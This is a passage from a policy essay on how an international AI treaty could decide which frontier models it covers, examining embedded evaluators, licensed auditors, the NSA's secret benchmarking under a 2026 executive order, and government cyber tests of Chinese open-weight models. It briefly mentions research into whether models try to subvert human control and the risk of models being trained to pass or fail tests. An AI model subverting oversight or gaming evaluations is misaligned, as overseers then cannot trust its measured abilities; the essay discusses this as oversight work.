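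OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Transluce will judge the quality of the company's own alignment tests. None of these projects is designed to test whether a model's abilities exceed a threshold, so a treaty would need to give embedded evaluators a different assignment.

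Critics of the OpenAI programme have focused on access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can confirm it independently. This is a serious limit when deciding whether a treaty covers a model, because an engineer may be the only person who knows that the company ran a stronger test and left it out of its report. OpenAI replied that no standards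 for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

An evaluator that refuses a company's payment still depends on it in other ways. METR can afford to refuse payment because it has raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that the group shares a building with some of them, as METR discloses. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The revocable authority matters more for a treaty, because evaluators who can lose their access have a reason to avoid a confrontation even if nobody threatens them. Replacing them with people who have no friends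 in the industry would not change that.

Other evaluators have closer business links to the companies they test. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role at OpenAI to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

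### Licensed auditors and who should hire them

Several American proposals would bring these voluntary arrangements under a licensing system. The government would set safety goals and license private "independent verification organisations", which would compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials and can update their standards faster. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, who would examine the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five independent verification organisations.

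The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, objects in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that under these schemes, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. If three auditors hold licences and one is known to use short tests, a developer close to a threshold will prefer that auditor, and the other two will lose business until they shorten their own tests. Competition would push all the auditors down towards the minimum standard set by the licence.

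The institute proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a reason to test carefully. This could work well for accidents that lead to lawsuits, but it suits a treaty less well. The harm from a model wrongly left outside the treaty could exceed what any insurer can pay, and much of it could fall on foreigners with no practical way to claim. A government that wanted to keep its companies' models outside the treaty could also promise to bail out their insurers.

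Advocates of private auditing had already accepted much of the criticism. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry in either direction, and for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accounting firms of listed American companies. It treats other ways of paying auditors as an urgent question. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from such a system.

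These safeguards address the objection about shopping around better than the objection about payment, because an auditor that follows every rule still depends on its clients for income. Using a levy on all developers to pay for audits, and having an independent body assign the auditors, would address both objections. But it would also end the competition for clients that supporters of licensed auditors count on to keep standards up to date.

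Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of confidence that an audit can give. The first is the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible. Two hostile states would want something like the fourth level before accepting a developer's claim that the treaty doesn't cover its model. For now, a private audit can catch carelessness and some dishonesty, but a company determined to cheat could pass it.

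### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

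The AI companies' plan is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The AI companies' plan has no government oversight, and the companies have not said what enforcement powers it would include.

A common test standard could still make it harder for a developer to get a low score by testing lightly, by specifying the setup, the number of attempts and the minimum effort. But the three founders would all benefit from a high threshold or an easy test, and companies outside the group, including Chinese ones, would have had no part in writing either. A treaty body could use the authority's technical methods but choose the test and threshold itself.

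### What a treaty could leave to developers

A treaty could safely accept a developer's declaration that its own model is covered, because the developer knows the model best and takes on the treaty's burdens by declaring it. A few companies might exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers, but the main result would be that those companies took on unnecessary duties.

Developers could also report their own training computation, as they do in the EU, if they keep records an inspector can check. They could run the most demanding tests on their own machines, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For those tests, a treaty body should choose the tasks, keep them secret until the test begins, set the minimum effort in advance and have someone present. The developer should keep complete logs so that another tester can check whether it made a real effort. This would make it more likely that a false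 declaration could be proved, while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

A developer's finding that the treaty does not cover its model should be final only if the model is far below the threshold. The developer's declaration could be enough for a model that was trained with a hundredth of the computation of the leading models and scores poorly on public tests, because a treaty body has to save its testers for the close cases. Near the threshold, the developer's finding should be provisional, and the treaty's duties should apply until someone the developer did not choose confirms the finding.

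The evaluator would also need a protected way to report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies received private reports and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI board committee. Evaluators therefore already produce full reports, and a treaty could require them to send these to the treaty body before anyone redacts a public version. Contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 bar testers from disclosing results from unreleased models without written approval, but at least one version makes an exception for disclosures that the law requires. If states wrote the reporting duty into domestic law, a contract with this exception would not stop an evaluator from reporting a missed model.

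Even with these protections, an evaluator's nationality would matter. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept that an American model falls outside the treaty because a Californian nonprofit chosen by the model's developer said so, and the US government would have the same doubts about a Chinese auditor. Embedded evaluators can give a home state better evidence for deciding whether a model is covered, but a state that objects will want a tester it helped choose.

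## The United States: an intelligence agency decides which models are covered

In the United States, an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), decides which AI models need the government's attention. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect military networks. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, its director determines what counts as a "covered frontier model". The order binds no other country. But many of the strongest models are American, so the United States would often be the home state under a treaty, and it might well want the NSA to make its coverage decisions.

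### The text of the order

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, disagreed over who should test such models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Under an early draft, the government would have asked developers for 90 days' access before release. Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The final version shortens the requested access to up to 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

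Section 3(a) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build "a classified benchmarking process". The process measures "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored.

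The wording leaves some doubt about how far the director's power extends. Read literally, "such a determination" refers to the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) and most other accounts take it to include deciding whether a particular model exceeds the threshold. On that reading, the director makes the final decision on both the threshold and which models exceed it. The order doesn't create a body to review those decisions, and under section 5(c) it gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

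Section 3(b) also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that get it early so that they can strengthen their defences. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

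Developers can choose whether to give the NSA access to a model, but the NSA can assess the model and call it covered either way. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote on X, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Without the developer's help, though, the NSA may have only black-box access, and before release it may have none.

The benchmark is also narrower than most proposed treaties would need. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a dangerous biological virus would score below the threshold.

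### Models held back

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration restricted access to two models without using the framework. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access worldwide. According to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the department relied on an export-control power that no one had previously used to restrict access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

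In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, which made the framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen the government act against a competitor.

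Section 3(c) does little to protect developers from this kind of pressure. A commentary in Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, so it gave up nothing by disclaiming one. The section also leaves the government's other powers intact, including export controls.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article doesn't give the models' names, the reasons or the legal basis, so it is unclear whether these were orders or requests that companies chose to follow. If a model is never released, outsiders can't tell whether its developer dropped it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra,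 or the government objected.

VandeHei also described an intervention that didn't depend on deciding whether a model was covered. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether they all did.

### The unpublished framework

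On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. The White House went over it with selected companies the next day. It didn't let them scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

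Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed at the meetings. A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions, and one source summed up the government's message to developers as "you know what I mean". The review involves various officials rather than a single office, so it is unclear whether the NSA's secret score determines whether a model is covered or is one piece of evidence among several.

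The administration encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. The NSA therefore avoids testing versions that will soon change, but a developer's own staff may have used a model for months before anyone decides whether it is covered. The Hugging Face break-in happened during this period of internal use.

The framework excludes open-weight models, although anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought the framework was never suited to Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because it relies on developers' cooperation. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding open-weight models.

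The NSA wants more than the framework provides. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in late August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One noted that "access" could mean buying a company's service, running a model on government computers or testing it for security. Kosiba didn't say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the participants, the legal basis and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the secret benchmarks and thresholds. It argued that Congress can't oversee a programme without seeing its terms, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify.

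On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government cited Exemption 1, which protects classified information, as one of its legal grounds for withholding the framework. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps only some passages are classified, but the government also said it couldn't release any part separately.

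That month Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, had asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most for a treaty because, without the framework's text, other governments can't tell whether an American developer that joined could still let them test its model.

### The case for the NSA

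Testing a model for hacking ability requires skilled hackers. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the leading models in this way. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. Civilian institutes may dispute that the NSA is the only capable agency, but few could match its experience of breaking into well-defended networks. The NSA also has secure buildings and computers for handling material that foreign spies would want to steal.

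The NSA's knowledge of threats is harder to replace. Whether a model is dangerous depends partly on what attackers can already do and which defences they have failed to break. The NSA knows much of this from intelligence it can't share with a civilian tester. The encryption episode is an example, since professional codebreakers are well placed to judge whether new mathematics threatens real systems. Classifying the test tasks also stops developers from training their models to pass or fail them.

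These are strong reasons for the NSA to run the tests, but weaker reasons for its director to set the threshold, which also requires weighing security against the burden on developers and their customers. They don't justify hiding which models the government has reviewed. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration in June about reports that it had told CAISI, a civilian body that has published tests of Chinese models, to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If the reports were right, the government was stopping CAISI from publishing just as it gave more power to the NSA, whose reviews are secret.

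### The secret threshold

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some technical details secret. She objects that developers can't predict whether their models will be covered. Export-control rules have long dealt with this problem by publishing simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests a public measure of computation or capability that shows when a review applies, backed by secret tests.

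The administration might reply that publishing a list of dangerous abilities would reveal to adversaries what the NSA fears most. That argument could justify withholding details, such as which kind of network a model must break into. It is less convincing for a general description, because AI companies publish their own.

Another reply is that the government doesn't yet have a settled threshold to disclose. A column in Semafor compares AI testing to the early days of aviation and concludes that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations likewise considers the definition of a covered model the order's most difficult provision. The lack of a settled threshold makes the secrecy look less sinister, but it is a poor defence of decisions the administration has already taken. If officials have held back models without a settled standard, developers have even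 more need to know why.

### No appeal and no second opinion

Developers that disagree with the NSA have no equivalent of the written reasons and court review available in the EU. De Mooy calls for a written explanation, with narrow redactions, and an appeal to another part of government. She would also let a developer release its model if the review missed its deadline. This would protect developers from endless delay, but other parties to a treaty would probably prefer the EU's rule, which keeps duties in force during a dispute.

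Defenders of the order can argue that a voluntary programme doesn't need a way to appeal, because developers can leave. The Anthropic case weakens this argument, because the government had other ways to stop the company's models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would be a useful check on technical errors and wouldn't require publishing the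 test. But the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors, so a rival state would hardly regard them as independent.

### A tester that also attacks

The NSA already uses versions of Mythos. According to Defense One, officials told The New York Times that the agency is using the model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A related directive requires intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay.

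The NSA therefore has its own interest in the models it examines. With early access, it may find new flaws that let it break into foreign networks before anyone repairs them. If a treaty restricted how governments could use covered models, the agency would also have a reason to exclude a model that its own operations depended on.

The NSA's staff are good testers because they have experience attacking networks, and a body without that experience would miss more of the dangerous models. The order also requires rules on confidentiality and on how the government uses the models it receives. Kosiba added that people would check that the agency's use of AI complies with the law. These safeguards might satisfy an American developer worried about its trade secrets, but they would do little to reassure the Chinese government, whose networks the NSA is trying to enter.

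### What another treaty party could accept

Under the hypothetical treaty on models that can break into company networks, an American developer builds a closed model, Alder, and the NSA finds that the treaty doesn't cover it. Another party to the treaty suspects that it does, but sees only the NSA's finding.

How far the finding should reassure that party depends on its trust in the NSA. Say it initially puts the chance that Alder is above the threshold at 40%. A competent and honest test would clear 10% of the models above the threshold and 95% of those below it. If the other party trusts the test completely, the NSA's finding lowers its estimate to

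(0.4 × 0.10) / (0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

Now suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the United States would have cleared Alder whatever the test showed. The chance of a clearance rises to 55% for a model above the threshold and 97.5% for one below it, and the same calculation gives about 27%. A much better test would change that figure little, because most of the remaining doubt is about the NSA's honesty.

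Other states would more easily accept a finding that Alder is covered, just as they would if its developer declared it covered. But they might still object if the American government used the finding to cut off their companies' access, as it cut off foreign users in June. They would also have to know about the finding, and the American government publishes no list of covered models.

If China's intelligence service cleared a Chinese model this way, American officials would demand evidence, so a treaty would have to give both countries the same right to ask for it.

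Some of that evidence needn't reveal the test. The NSA could run its tasks on several open-weight models that the other party also has, and report which ones exceeded the threshold. The other party could then test those models and estimate where the NSA had set the threshold. If even the weakest model exceeded it, the NSA would not have set it too high. This wouldn't prove that the NSA had put as much effort into testing Alder, so the agency would also need to disclose the kind of access it had, the number of attempts and the computing budget. It could publish old tasks once it had replaced them.

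Someone else would have to test Alder to remove the remaining doubt, but the American framework may prevent this. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting access for allied countries' AI safety institutes weakens both the shared evidence and the trust that governments would need in a crisis. If the framework forbids giving foreign governments access, the United States would have to change it before even a close ally could repeat the NSA's test.

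## Kimi K3 and DeepSeek: governments test a rival country's models

A foreign government that doubted the NSA's finding on a closed American model could do little to check it. Checking a Chinese model has been easier because China's leading developers have often published their models' weights. American and British government testers have examined several Chinese models since 2025 without needing the Chinese government's consent. None of the results determined whether a treaty or law applied to a model, but an objecting state would probably also start by running its own tests.

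### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, covers two tests of hacking ability that the British and American institutes ran while the model was still closed.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 known security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and builds the most powerful attack it can. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker wants.

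Kimi K3 scored 32% in a study of cyberattack ability, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

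The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it. The hypothetical treaty's definition requires breaking into a well-defended network, so completing this attack would not show that a model met it.

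The institutes ran only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. One likely difficulty is that a company hosting a model can record the questions, so testers are reluctant to send it secret tasks. The institutes based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

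The institutes also switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, before testing them. Customers get the models with these safeguards on, so the American scores overstate what an ordinary customer could do. But switching them off was the right choice for a treaty based on ability. It didn't put Kimi K3 at an obvious disadvantage, because Kimi K3's own safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attacks.

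### One success in ten attempts

Suppose a treaty covered every model that could complete this simulated attack. Negotiators would have to decide how often a model must succeed. Kimi K3 would be covered if one success in ten attempts were enough, but not if it had to succeed half the time:

| Model | Successes in ten attempts | "At least once" | "At least half the time" | 95% interval for the true success rate |
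|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 | Covered | Not covered | 0.3% to 45% |
| A leading US model | 6 | Covered | Covered | 26% to 88% |
| Another leading US model | 7 | Covered | Covered | 35% to 93% |

The intervals show how little ten attempts reveal about a model's true success rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of attempts. For Kimi K3, the lower limit L is the rate at which even one success would have had only a 2.5% chance:

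1 − (1 − L)^10 = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.3%

The upper limit U is the rate at which one success or none would have had only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − U)^10 + 10 × U × (1 − U)^9 = 0.025, so U ≈ 45%

Kimi K3's true rate is therefore probably below half, so the stricter rule would fairly reliably exclude it. The American models' status is less certain. Testers would miss a model with a true success rate of 60% in about 17% of ten-attempt tests, because it would succeed fewer than five times.

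Luck matters more under the "at least once" rule. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of failing all ten attempts. If two states each ran the same honest test of ten attempts on that model, there would be a 45% chance that only one of them saw a success.

More attempts would make this error less likely but another more likely. With 29 attempts, the chance of missing the 10% model falls below 5%, but a model that succeeds only 1% of the time would have a 25% chance of at least one success. That success would wrongly bring the model under a treaty meant for models that succeed at least 10% of the time. Negotiators should set the true success rate they care about, the number of attempts and the risk of each error they will accept.

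A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can try again. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that one full run of the same attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, 29 runs would cost about $1,330, which both a testing institute and a criminal gang could afford. But on a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, so a model that fails nine times in ten is less dangerous than its one success suggests.

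The security firm Irregular already uses the lenient rule, which counts a single success. It credited GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, with completing 3 of 13 attack scenarios "at least once", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That figure means little without the number of attempts at each scenario.

Kimi K3 had a computing budget of up to 100 million tokens for each attempt, and UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes an agent's measured ability. If a treaty fixed the success rate but not the budget, the tester could change the result by changing the budget.

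### How GLM-5.3's score rose from 3.8% to 52.1%

Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it had made a much larger error than chance would explain. In October 2026 it ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, also an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 scored 3.8%, far below its predecessor's 17.5%, although other testers had reported that the newer model was better at hacking.

The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings together, which affected whether the model could still use its earlier reasoning and whether its reasoning mode was explicitly on. GLM-5.3's score rose to 52.1%, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 21.0%. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't tell how much each setting contributed.

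The Japanese institute also compared its result with two others. Z.ai's own figure was about 8.70 points out of 16, or 54%. CAISI's was about 9.8 points, or 61%, but CAISI counted the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese testers generally allowed one. If a treaty covered models that scored at least 60%, GLM-5.3 would be covered only under CAISI's result. If the threshold were 50%, it would be covered under all three results, but not under the Japanese institute's first result.

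A home state that wanted to keep GLM-5.3 out of a treaty could have stopped at the 3.8% score and reported it without falsifying anything. The Japanese institute kept looking because the result seemed implausible given the older model's score. A treaty could require testers to run each new model alongside an older one with a well-known score, and to hand over their logs, which revealed the fault in this case.

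Even competent testers probably miss some of what a model can do. UK AISI wrote that its setup likely underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it hadn't tried to get the best performance out of each one.

### DeepSeek and "American AI dominates"

CAISI's first public evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking than the best DeepSeek model. The announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, CAISI's parent agency: "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

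Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out that the comparison left out DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2.

Lutnick's boast doesn't make the scores wrong. Anyone could download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the public benchmarks. That December, CAISI published an evaluation of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in a much drier tone and reached a similar conclusion. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40.0% of the tasks on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. But it got the top score of the seven models on one of the mathematics tests, which CAISI would have had reason to leave out if it had only wanted to praise American models.

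CAISI has since taken more precautions. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it fixed its benchmarks in advance so that it couldn't select ones that made the model look weak. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's message.

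To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. In simplified form, the chance that a model solves a task is

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance of success. A treaty could set its threshold on such a scale, which would let testers replace old tasks without changing the threshold. The states would first have to agree on which tasks count. CAISI's overall scale gives five fields equal weight, so a model that was excellent at hacking and poor at mathematics could get an average score.

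The choice of tests had a large effect on V4 Pro's ranking. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. A treaty covering every model as capable as the best ones of six months before would have included V4 Pro under DeepSeek's figures and excluded it under CAISI's. The rival government's test gave the lower score here because DeepSeek was advertising a product and no duties depended on the result, but a treaty would change both sides' incentives.

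Some of the evidence for the larger gap comes from tests that DeepSeek could not repeat. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Because the tasks are secret, DeepSeek and the Chinese government have to trust CAISI's result. Lutnick's boast is most damaging for private tests like this one, because it gives them a reason to distrust CAISI. The official mission of CAISI's successor includes assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. China could quote that mission in any dispute over a private test.

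### How China has responded

Chinese officials have objected to the policies surrounding these tests. In March 2025, after reports that the US Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from government devices, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning opposed "politicizing trade and technological issues", according to the state newspaper China Daily (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*).

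Four days after the Kimi K3 assessment, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of smearing Chinese AI companies and called its threats of sanctions a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry was responding to American accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models by training on their outputs. It rejected the charge and argued that the practice was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The ministry didn't dispute a test score in either statement, so the statements don't show which parts of the institutes' methods China would contest.

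A low test score can serve China's interests. Shen, writing in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, presented the Kimi K3 result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese models. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that Chinese officials had embraced the model as proof of home-grown innovation, although some Chinese developers were unconvinced. Under a treaty, a government in that position would have to choose between praising its company's model and arguing that it was too weak to be covered.

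A Chinese institute could not easily have repeated the tests of American models in the Kimi K3 comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China and would probably not switch off safeguards for a Chinese government tester. The institute could run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on its own computers, but that model is much weaker than OpenAI's best.

### Late and missing results

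American critics of CAISI have complained less about its methods than about how slowly it publishes. A former State Department official, in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. Publication has been faster since:

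| Model | Released | US results published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days |

Part of the wait for GLM-5.3 was due to its developer, Z.ai, which held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, but NIST (2026) released the results nine days later.

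Unpublished results are a more serious problem. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 to ask why the government had reportedly blocked CAISI from publishing assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and that two of its leaders had left since April. CAISI published its GLM-5.3 assessment a month later, so any block was not complete.

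Censorship doesn't affect whether a model can break into a network. If a government can choose which results to release, other states can't tell whether the published ones are typical. It could publish only the tests in which a rival's model did well, to argue that a treaty should cover the model. A treaty could require testers to register each test before running it and to publish the result by a fixed date, whatever it was.

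The British results are also incomplete. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were released. TechInformed reported that Moonshot had released them, but by late November UK AISI's list of posts still showed only one assessment of Kimi K3, from July, which used a reduced set of tests before the weights were released.

The former State Department official argues that joint assessments with allies would make restrictions on Chinese models harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. Britain's involvement probably made the Kimi K3 result more credible in Europe. But in the same article, the official proposes using test results to justify restrictions and urges the United States to "go on offense" against China's AI developers. A Chinese official who read the article would have little reason to treat a joint American and British test as neutral.

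### What open weights make possible

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running the model on its own cloud servers instead of through Z.ai's service. Z.ai therefore could not read the questions, slow the model down or substitute a weaker version, and neither the company nor the Chinese government had to agree to the test.

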